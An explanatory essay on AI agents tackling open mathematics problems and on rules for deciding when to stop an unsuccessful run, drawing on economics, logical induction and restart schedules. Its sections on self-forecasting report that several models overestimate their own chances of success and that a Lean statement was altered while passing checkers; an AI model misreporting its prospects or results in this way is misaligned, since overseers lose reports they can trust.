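The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning its speed grows without bound in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

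OpenAI began its effort on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran a new internal model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The rumour was wrong and came from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity and are not on the prize list. The search succeeded, even though OpenAI had started it partly because of mistaken evidence that such problems were within reach.

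OpenAI left the answer open by giving some groups of agents versions of the Navier-Stokes problem in which the flow always stays smooth and other groups versions in which it can break down. Early on, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents there from the other Millennium problems. The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found a flow that breaks down about 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. In its account, OpenAI mentions no limit on time or tokens.

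The Navier-Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used for a rough comparison, the tokens would cost $6.5 million. Binder estimates that the computing alone cost $2.7 million.

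All the problems together used about 300 billion tokens, so 170 billion went to the other problems. Some of those went to the Euler result, and OpenAI does not say how many went to problems that produced nothing. Still, of the five accounts, only this one gives enough information to put an upper bound on the tokens used in failed attempts.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of the problems the agents left behind. OpenAI had no proof that it was out of reach and did not need one to move on, because another problem looked better. Eleven weeks later, Alpöge announced a proof.

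### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000.

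This time there was a denominator. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution (63% of results) | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof (42% of results) | about 156 | 3.9% |

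Leech and colleagues gave the percentages in the first column on 10 October. Another 27% of the results solve special cases. OpenAI promised further Lean proofs, so the last row should rise.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics. Even if the withdrawals removed three problems from the count, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Undiscovered errors matter more, since more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof.

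The three-hour figure covers results only. The announcement doesn't give the length of the other 3,628 attempts, and the cost of a success depends mostly on them. There were 9.75 attempts without a result for each one with a result. If a failed attempt took L hours on average, the computing per result was

3 + 9.75 × L hours.

| Average length of a failed attempt | Computing per result | Computing per full solution |
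|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 hours | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 hours | 237 hours | 377 hours |

If each failed attempt lasts three hours, Leech and colleagues' price range becomes about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

The failed runs may not have been that short. If every run had the same limit and the failures used all of it, they took longer on average than the successes. If the model gave up early, as models often do with open problems, they may have taken much less time. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to try again, because giving up after twenty minutes is little evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

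OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Its announcement also doesn't state how many times the model tried each problem, so a result that came from one prompt may have taken five tries with that prompt. At least one headline result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, came from outside the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

They also compare the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A reader can't tell whether the model did worse or the list was harder without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems in each case. The rumoured 2% for August can't be interpreted without that information either.

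### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement of 20 November lists a timeline from 6 October to 16 November.

This proof took more than one prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes choosing the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and finding the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied decisive steps and "far outpaced" him towards the end. The run had an expert who could tell a promising failure from a useless one and redirect the work, which is a different kind of control from a minimum of eight hours or a limit of 400 turns. The run ended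 with a complete Lean proof of about 17 million lines.

Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The cost per success therefore can't be calculated, and it would also have to include any attempts that people at Anthropic made on other conjectures.

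Almost nobody expected the result so soon. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it predicted 2035. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". An agent that relied on such a forecast of its own to decide whether to attempt the proof would have declined.

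### What a proof checker can confirm

Mathematicians could establish within days that the run had succeeded, even though nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean. A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument. Maier reports that Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted the proof, and that two tools confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's shared library, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

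On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a human proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

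A proof that Lean accepts still needs some checking. Torres lists four things that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asks about any Lean proof: whether it compiles, whether it proves the theorem it is supposed to prove, whether it depends on a bug in the checker, and whether the theorem in Lean means the same as the original claim in words. Checking the last point would have caught the altered Goldbach statement that passed all six of Karazoupis's checkers. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes does not correspond to the written one, so one can be correct while the other contains an error.

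On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

Formalising a long proof used to take too much work to be practical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page proof by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming that a research article takes 20 times as much effort as an undergraduate textbook of the same length. Checking a proof can still cost more than finding it. Binder puts the average computing cost at $110 for a solution, based on nine problems with usable data, and $940 for a Lean formalisation, based on 49. Someone who budgets only for the search may be unable to check the proof it produces.

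The 3,628 problems without a result have no such certificate. A checker can show that one of these tasks was impossible only if someone gives it another proof, for example of the opposite claim.

OpenAI's decision to pursue both answers to Navier-Stokes helped, but it did not remove the difficulty. The flow that breaks down has an outside force acting on it, while the versions of the problem in which the flow always stays smooth assume no such force, so the result settled the prize problem without refuting those versions. When the run ended, the groups that had been trying to prove them still could not tell whether their task was possible.

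### What the human record would have predicted

Binder's analysis, published on 2 December, shows how poor a guide past experience would have been. With help from Anthropic's model Fable, Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, an index of mathematical literature, mention them. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved the top 300 at a rate of about 1% a year, which hardly varied with rank. Since May 2026, 95 of the 300 have been solved, more than 25 years of progress at the old pace. The speed-up was smallest for problems ranked 11 to 30 (39 times) and largest for the top ten (96 times).

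Because the ranking includes unsolved problems, a company cannot improve these figures by not reporting its failures. The method still has weaknesses. Mentions measure how much mathematicians write about a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. The recent count includes proofs that nobody has fully checked, though Binder argues that the jump would remain even if several of them turned out to be wrong. The figure for the top ten is based on five problems. If the list omits problems that people settled decades ago and stopped mentioning, the historical rate is too low.

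The human rates are also per year and don't account for effort. They reflect however many mathematicians happened to be working on a problem, whereas OpenAI's winning group alone could put up to 880,000 agent-hours into Navier-Stokes in 88 hours. At 1% a year, the chance of solving a given problem in any 88-hour period is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who applied that figure to Navier-Stokes on 1 September would not have approved a run costing millions of dollars. A rule based on the human record would also have ruled out the cycle double cover run and the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

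The new rate could mislead people just as badly in the other direction. The problems settled in six months may have been the easiest for current models, in which case the remaining 205 will be settled more slowly. After the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market implied a chance above 50% that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction but also thinks 5% was too low.

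Published successes also raise expectations. A reader who knows only the cycle double cover prompt could conclude that a firm order to keep going is all a model needs to prove a conjecture. OpenAI may have given the same order for a hundred other conjectures without result, and nobody outside the company could tell. The October release does include a record of the attempts, and about 94% of its problems ended without a full solution. Someone who gave an agent one of those problems, with the same effort and an instruction to return only with a complete proof, should have expected to have to stop the run themselves.

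## Deciding when further effort is no longer worth its cost

Someone who expects to stop a run themselves needs a way to decide when. They can compare the cost of the next hour with its likely benefit, even if they don't know whether the task can succeed. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001), an economics paper, derives this comparison for an investor who pays in instalments for a research project that may turn out to be hopeless.

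### The rule for one task

Let p be the chance, before any work, that the task can succeed. Let F(t) be the chance that the agent would have succeeded by hour t if it can. An agent that has reached hour t with nothing is in one of two situations. Either the task is impossible, which had a chance of 1 − p, or it is possible and the agent hasn't got there yet, which had a chance of p(1 − F(t)). By Bayes' rule, the chance that success is possible is now

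p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t)).

This fraction shrinks as F(t) grows, so fruitless hours count against the task. Multiplying it by the success rate per hour (the chance of succeeding in the next hour, given that success is possible and has not yet come) gives the overall chance of success in the next hour. The agent should continue while

chance that success is possible × success rate per hour × value of success > cost per hour.

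Choosing the best stopping time in advance gives the same condition. If an agent plans to give up at hour T, its expected gain is the value of success times pF(T), and its expected cost is that of the hours it works. Moving T slightly later raises both, and the inequality holds exactly when the expected gain rises faster than the expected cost.

Suppose the initial probability p that the task is achievable is 0.3, the success rate if it is achievable is a constant 0.1 per hour, success is worth $1,000 and an hour costs $10. The first hour has an expected return of about 0.3 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $30, three times its cost. The expected return equals the cost when the probability that the task is achievable has fallen to 0.1. Each hour without success multiplies the odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so they fall from 3:7 to 1:9 after 10 × ln(27/7), or about 13.5 hours.

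An agent following this plan succeeds 22% of the time, which is worth $222 on average. Successful runs end early, so the average run lasts 11.7 hours and costs $117, leaving an expected gain of about $105. Bergemann and Hege's formula breaks this gain down by whether the task was possible. The agent gains $667 on average if it was and loses $135 if it wasn't.

The agent also gives up on 26% of the tasks it could eventually have done. Giving up later would let it finish some of them, but the extra hours it would spend on impossible tasks would outweigh the benefit.

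### How far the answer moves

The next table keeps the success rate and the hourly cost and changes the other two numbers.

| Initial chance that success is possible | Success worth $1,000 | Success worth $10,000 | Success worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Don't start | 16.5 hours | 39.6 hours |
| 0.3 | 13.5 hours | 37.5 hours | 60.6 hours |
| 0.6 | 26.0 hours | 50.0 hours | 73.1 hours |
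| 0.9 | 43.9 hours | 67.9 hours | 91.0 hours |

Once a task is worth starting, making success ten times as valuable extends the deadline for giving up by only about a day. A user who can't decide whether a proof is worth $10,000 or $100,000 can still set that deadline to within a factor of about two.

As the success rate rises, the time an agent should spend on a task first increases and then decreases. With p at 0.3 and success worth $1,000, an agent with a rate of 0.02 per hour shouldn't start. At 0.1 per hour it should give up after 13.5 hours without success, and at 1 per hour after only 3.7, because each hour a faster agent works without success is stronger evidence that there is nothing to find.

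The deadline comes earlier if costs rise during the run, as they do when the software resends a growing transcript. If the hourly cost starts at $10 and rises by $1 every hour, the agent in the first example stops after about 7 hours.

Setting p to 1 removes the deadline. If the agent is certain that success is possible, failure never lowers that probability, and at a constant success rate the next hour always looks as good as the first. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed. An agent that took this literally and applied the rule would never stop on its own.

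Smaller errors in p do limited damage. If the true chance is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.6, it works for up to 26 hours and its expected gain falls from $105 to $68. If it believes the chance is 0.9, it works for up to 44 hours and loses $41 on average.

### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

Comparing one hour at a time works when the expected return from another hour only falls. Suppose an agent needs 20 hours to build its tools, after which its success rate is 0.1 per hour, and success is worth $10,000. The success rate is zero while it builds the tools, so an agent that compares one hour at a time would refuse to start. Yet the whole plan has an expected gain of about $2,440, even after counting the $200 for preparation.

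Many projects start slowly in this way. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) models a project with two stages, each of which ends at a random time with the same constant rate. If that rate is 0.1 per hour, the chance of finishing the project in the next hour starts at zero and rises to about 0.05 after 10 hours and 0.075 after 30, assuming that the project is possible and still unfinished. For such tasks, the agent has to compare whole plans by calculating the expected gain for each possible stopping time. It then picks the best one, or declines the task if even that one has an expected loss.

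The formula also assumes that the agent learns nothing except that it hasn't succeeded yet, but real runs produce lemmas, error messages and near misses. Suppose the agent in the first example reaches hour 13.5 and proves a lemma that it is three times as likely to find if the full proof exists than if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1 to 9 back to 3 to 9, a 25% chance, and the agent has reason to work for another 11 hours. However, someone has to estimate that factor of three, and a model biased toward continuing could overestimate it for almost any lemma.

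The one-step rule, which compares the next hour's expected return with its cost, leaves out what the agent might learn by continuing. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the task is possible, so that another hour of ordinary work brings in $8 on average and costs $10. The rule says to stop, but a $10 test that showed for certain whether success was possible would still be worth running. In 8% of cases the agent would learn that it should carry on to the end, for an average gain of $900, which makes the test worth $72. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the value of continuing when an agent can hand a task to a stronger model. At each step, the agent compares the cost of handing over now with the cost of taking one more step and then making the best choice, working backwards from the last step.

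Partial results are easier to account for, because their value can be subtracted from the hourly cost. If each hour of a counterexample search adds table entries that somebody would pay $4 for, the net cost of an hour falls from $10 to $6, and the agent in the first example should work for 19 hours. If the entries are worth more than $10 an hour, the agent has no reason to stop, because the table alone covers the cost of the search.

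Effort can also make an impossible task possible. Kudinova (2023) analyses this case, in which successful investment turns a bad project into a good one. The investor's belief may then settle at one level, with the investor continuing indefinitely. Suppose each hour of work gives the agent a 2% chance of making an impossible task possible, perhaps by inventing a new method. Failure lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is possible, and the prospect of an invention raises it. With a success rate of 0.1, the two effects balance at 0.2. That is above the threshold of 0.1, so the agent never stops. This is correct if the 2% figure is right, but if the true figure is zero, the agent will never detect the mistake from its own belief, however long it runs.

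Idle hours are a more ordinary problem. As Bergemann and Hege point out, an investor learns nothing about a project from money they don't put into it. The Codex agent that was only waiting for its sub-agents gathered no evidence about whether its task was possible, so the formula should not have counted that time.

The threshold equals the hourly cost divided by the product of the success rate and the value of success, so it falls towards zero as the value grows. If the success rate is constant and p is below 1, any finite value gives a finite deadline. But someone who wants a proof "at any cost" has set the threshold to zero, and no amount of failure will bring the chance down that far.

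### Finding the numbers

Cost is the easiest input to estimate. Models are poor at predicting their own token use before a task, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found with eight frontier models on coding tasks, but a short trial makes cost estimates much more accurate. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), predictions of a new task's cost from four earlier tasks were off by a median of 161%. One trial run, costing 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten trials cut it to 25%. These results come from a very small set of tasks, but the stopping rule needs only the cost of the next hour, which the software can estimate from its recorded spending.

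The natural source for p is the record of similar tasks, if there is one. But a record usually shows the share of runs that succeeded before they ended, which isn't the same as p. In the first example, runs of 13.5 hours would show a success rate of 22%, while p is 30%. An agent that used 22% by mistake would stop after 9.3 hours and give up only about $7 of expected gain. The mistake matters more when the recorded runs were short. If successes were still arriving steadily when the runs ended, the agent can't use the record to tell impossible tasks from slow ones.

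*Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) estimates the chance that an agent will solve a coding task that no agent has yet tried. It adapts item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which places test-takers and questions on a common scale. A language model describes the task from material such as the problem statement, the code and the tests, and each agent is represented by its model and its software. The method suits a company with thousands of past tickets. It is much less useful for an open conjecture, because one of the possible inputs, the finished solution, is missing and the outcomes of comparable tasks changed abruptly in 2026.

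### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

The meaning of "a 30% chance that this conjecture has a proof" is not obvious, because nothing about the question is random, and a reasoner with unlimited time could work out the answer from the axioms.

Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty this creates with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating it.

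"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a kind of stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A slow theorem prover publishes sentences as it proves them. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

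Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Every day it combines a growing list of traders, each on a fixed budget, into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. A trader who had spotted a pattern not reflected in the prices would profit from it, so the prices have to come to reflect the pattern.

The price of each sentence is guaranteed to converge. The limit is $1 if the axioms prove the sentence, $0 if they refute it, and strictly between the two if the sentence is independent of them. If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

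One of the theorems applies directly to the Goldbach program. If the program never halts, the reasoner learns to give almost no probability to its halting within any number of steps that a computable formula can specify. But if the axioms can't prove that it never halts, the probability the reasoner gives to its ever halting stays above zero forever. Stopping is therefore justified even if p doesn't approach zero, because the chance of success within any foreseeable time does.

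But the theory gives no date for this. Someone could wreck all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 and the sequence would still meet the criterion, which depends only on long-run behaviour. It is also impossible to compute how long to wait before the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and likewise for every other level below $1. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof and, in parallel, for a day when the price was below the level it should have reached. One of the searches would always finish, which would decide provability, and that is impossible for the same reason that safe cutoffs are uncomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

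What the shares pay for also matters. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that a market which paid only when somebody proved a sentence would price the sentence's provability. Logical induction avoids this, so a sentence and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 even if neither has a proof. An agent looking for a counterexample needs the probability that the conjecture is false, while an agent asked for a proof needs the probability that a proof exists, which is zero for an independent conjecture, however likely the conjecture is to be true.

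### Can models forecast their own success?

No formula gives p, the probability of success, for a hard problem, so developers might ask the model to estimate it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the forecast a stopping rule would need as the probability, at every step, that the whole run will end in success, given everything so far. The correctness of the current step is a poor substitute because long tasks have many valid routes.

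In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after seeing its failures, accepting about half by the fifth contract. Most of its profit came from this general caution, since it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

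All the models overestimated their chances of success, but they chose sensibly given those estimates. This is fairly encouraging for the stopping rule, because the models could weigh a chance of success against a cost.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for forecasts on 100 difficult software repairs. One copy of a model did the repair, and other copies estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work. The forecasts made during the work had these averages:

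| Model | True success rate | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

The agents' forecasts fell on average, and learning from a lack of success doesn't explain this. Accurate forecasts would rise in some runs and fall in others, and their average would stay at the true success rate throughout. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves this property for its own agents' beliefs. Confidence also fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and with Opus 4.5 it fell slightly more in the successful runs. A rule that stopped Opus 4.5 when its forecast dropped below 20% would have ended many successful runs along with the failed ones.

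Barkan and colleagues had earlier seen the opposite drift. When they asked for a new forecast after every tool call on another set of software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The direction of the drift seems to depend on the model and perhaps on the wording of the question, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence about the task.

Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%. If an agent in the first example used 99% for p when the true chance was 22%, it would work for up to 68 hours and lose about $330 on average. If it used 22%, it would stop after 9 hours and gain $47 on average.

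A developer can use a record of an agent's past forecasts and results to correct the forecasts' average error. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard statistical adjustment removed almost all of the overconfidence in its forecasts about finished repairs. But the original forecasts barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones. A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the adjustment, nearly every forecast is close to the average success rate, which the developer could have used without asking the model.

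Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate also reduced overconfidence, at about twice the cost. In one case, a one-line repair looked plausible but had failed, and a reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The copy asked to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

These three models are no longer current, but *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that every model it tested on command-line tasks was still overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. GLM-5.2, the largest of the models it reports in detail, was the least overconfident. On the harder set of tasks, the models' forecasts fell, but by less than their success rates did. If that pattern continues as tasks get harder, a model's forecast will be least reliable on the tasks that most need a stopping rule.

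Forecasts can also be too low, as Claude's very low forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was. One case isn't enough to conclude that models' forecasts about mathematics are generally too low, but a developer who had learned from coding tasks to lower every forecast would have made this one less accurate.

Training may help models make this decision. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model attempt each question several times, labels the question according to the results, and trains the model to decide between solving and delegating before it answers. Training can change which questions the model can solve, so the researchers test its decisions against fresh labels. The method needs questions that the model can attempt repeatedly and that someone can mark, and open conjectures have no known answers to mark against.

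### The cost of deciding

The stopping rule is a special case of Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 proposal that a program should choose its computations the way it chooses its actions, by weighing benefits against costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the program's eventual decision, if it continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the computing. When no available computation has a positive value, the program stops computing and acts on its current estimates.

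For an agent with one task, the computation is another hour of work, and the improvement is the chance of success times the value of success. The general idea also covers cases where extra thought gradually improves an answer. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where reasoning, calling tools, gathering evidence and checking results all take time.

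A forecast of failure doesn't settle whether more effort is worthwhile. A model that is 90% likely to fail on its first attempt may be almost certain to succeed on its second, or just as likely to fail on every attempt. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) reports that models could tell which reasoning problems were risky, but had trouble predicting which way of combining several model calls would be worth the extra compute.

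Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, so a program could evaluate whether that work is worth doing, then whether that evaluation is worth doing, and so on without end. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide a fixed amount of computing between solving a problem and planning how to solve it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) recounts that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but that some planning can work better than either none or an attempt at perfect planning. Programs usually look one step ahead and treat the next computation as if it were the last, as the stopping rule does.

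The example shows why the regress needn't go far. Suppose the agent can't tell whether p is 0.3 or 0.6. If it assumes 0.6 and the truth is 0.3, it loses about $38 of expected gain. If it assumes 0.3 and the truth is 0.6, it loses about $50. An investigation that costs more than $50 can't pay for itself, even if it gives the right answer. The agent could reasonably spend ten minutes on the question or skip it.

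### Choosing among several searches

An agent often has several things it could try, so stopping one search may just mean starting another. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved a version of this problem that economists call Pandora's problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals a prize drawn from a known probability distribution. The searcher can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize found.

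The solution gives each box an index, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. This is the size of a guaranteed prize at which the searcher would be indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box first. When delays don't matter, the index z of a box with cost c and random prize X solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't. The searcher opens boxes from highest index to lowest and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the index of every closed box. Each index depends only on its own box, so adding a box doesn't change the other indices.

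In Weitzman's example, a company would use only one of two technologies for making the same product. Waiting has a cost because money earns 10% interest per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Research time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a chance of 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Expected gain if the company researches only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
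| Index | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and is worth almost three times as much on its own. If omega succeeds, the company saves 240 and never pays for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. The expected gain is 56.3 starting with omega and 55.9 starting with alpha. The difference is small, but in general a long shot is worth trying early if success would make the other options unnecessary and failure would leave them available.

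If a box costs c to open and holds a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, its index is R − c/p when delays don't matter. If every box offers the same prize, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose two archives may each hold a copy of a missing document. One costs $20 to search and has a 10% chance of holding it, while the other costs $150 and has a 50% chance. The $20 archive has the higher chance per dollar, and starting there costs $155 on average, compared with $160 for starting with the other.

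Weitzman acknowledges that the rule is fragile. It assumes that the searcher pays for a box in full on opening it, so it doesn't cover research that the searcher pays for by the hour and can abandon midway, such as an agent's run. Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020), for instance, solves cases in which some boxes become available only after others, as when an agent must build a tool before using it.

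Of the assumptions in Weitzman's model, the independence of the boxes fits open conjectures worst. Five ways of proving the same statement all fail if no proof exists, so when the first fails, the agent should lower its estimate of the other four's chances. A failed search for a counterexample should slightly raise its estimate of the chances of finding a proof. Weitzman's index for each box doesn't depend on what the other boxes contain, so an agent that relied on the indexes would try the fifth approach with as much confidence as if the first four had never failed. The indexes are a better guide to choosing among unrelated tasks, where failure at one is little evidence about the next.

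## Effort schedules, staged budgets and tasks rewritten to end

The stopping rule and Weitzman's index both require a probability of success, which nobody can estimate well for an open conjecture. Computer scientists have devised schedules that don't need one. If success is possible, these schedules limit how much longer a search takes than if the searcher had known the right method or running time from the start.

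### Alternating and doubling

The simplest schedule, dovetailing, alternates between several searches. An agent asked to settle Goldbach's conjecture could spend odd turns on a proof and even turns on a counterexample. If the proof alone would take 300 turns, the agent finishes within 600 and never has to guess which search can succeed. With k searches, the agent needs at most k times as many turns as the quickest search would take alone.

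Dovetailing also works on an endless list, as in the search for an input that crashes a program, but it takes more steps. If each round starts one new search and advances every search started so far by one step, the tenth search starts in round 10. If that search needs 1,000 steps, it finishes in round 1,009, after about 510,000 steps across all searches.

Doubling the time budget after each failure suits a single method with an unknown running time. The agent gets one hour, then two, then four, until it succeeds. Suppose the task needs T hours and the agent starts over each time. The last failed budget was shorter than T, so the failed budgets add up to less than 2T. The successful budget is twice the last failed one, so it is also less than 2T, and the total is less than 4T.

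A 33-hour task comes close to this limit. The failed budgets from 1 to 32 hours add up to 63, and the next budget of 64 brings the total to 127 hours, or 96 if the agent stops as soon as it succeeds. If each budget is g times the last, the limit is g²/(g − 1) times T. Doubling gives the lowest limit, 4 times T. A g of 1.5 or 3 gives 4.5, and a g of 10 gives about 11.

Restarts can increase cost by a smaller percentage than they increase running time, because the late calls of a long run cost the most. In the earlier example without caching, separate runs of 100, 200 and 400 calls cost $565 together, a third more than the last run alone. An agent that saves its work and resumes it repeats nothing, so doubling its call budget only determines when it pauses.

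### Restarting a run that went wrong

Doubling assumes that the method takes the same time on every attempt, but a model's runs vary. Suppose a fresh run has a 10% chance of finding the right idea and finishing in an hour, and otherwise follows a wrong idea forever. Restarting every hour then takes 10 hours on average. Doubling does badly because it gives longer and longer budgets to runs that will never finish. More than half the time, it takes at least 64 hours. The average is infinite, since each attempt has twice the budget of the one before and is only 10% less likely to be needed.

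Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule for this situation in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). The runs last 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on. After every second run of a given length, the agent does one of twice that length. In the example, this schedule takes about 17 hours on average, without anyone needing to know that one hour was the right length.

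If the best restart schedule for a method takes L hours on average, Luby's sequence takes at most a constant times L log L. Luby and colleagues proved that no schedule chosen without knowledge of the running times can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A random version has a similar guarantee. Before each run, the agent draws a whole number t with probability proportional to 1/t² and gives the run t hours, so about 61% of runs get one hour.

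### Levin's search

Leonid Levin's 1973 search method runs every possible program at once. *Universal Search* (2003) explains it with the example of factoring a number. The first program on a list gets half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on until one of them outputs a factor. If the fastest program is i-th on the list, the search takes at most 2ⁱ times as long as that program alone, however large the number being factored. Levin recalls noticing that the method gives every search problem an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor.

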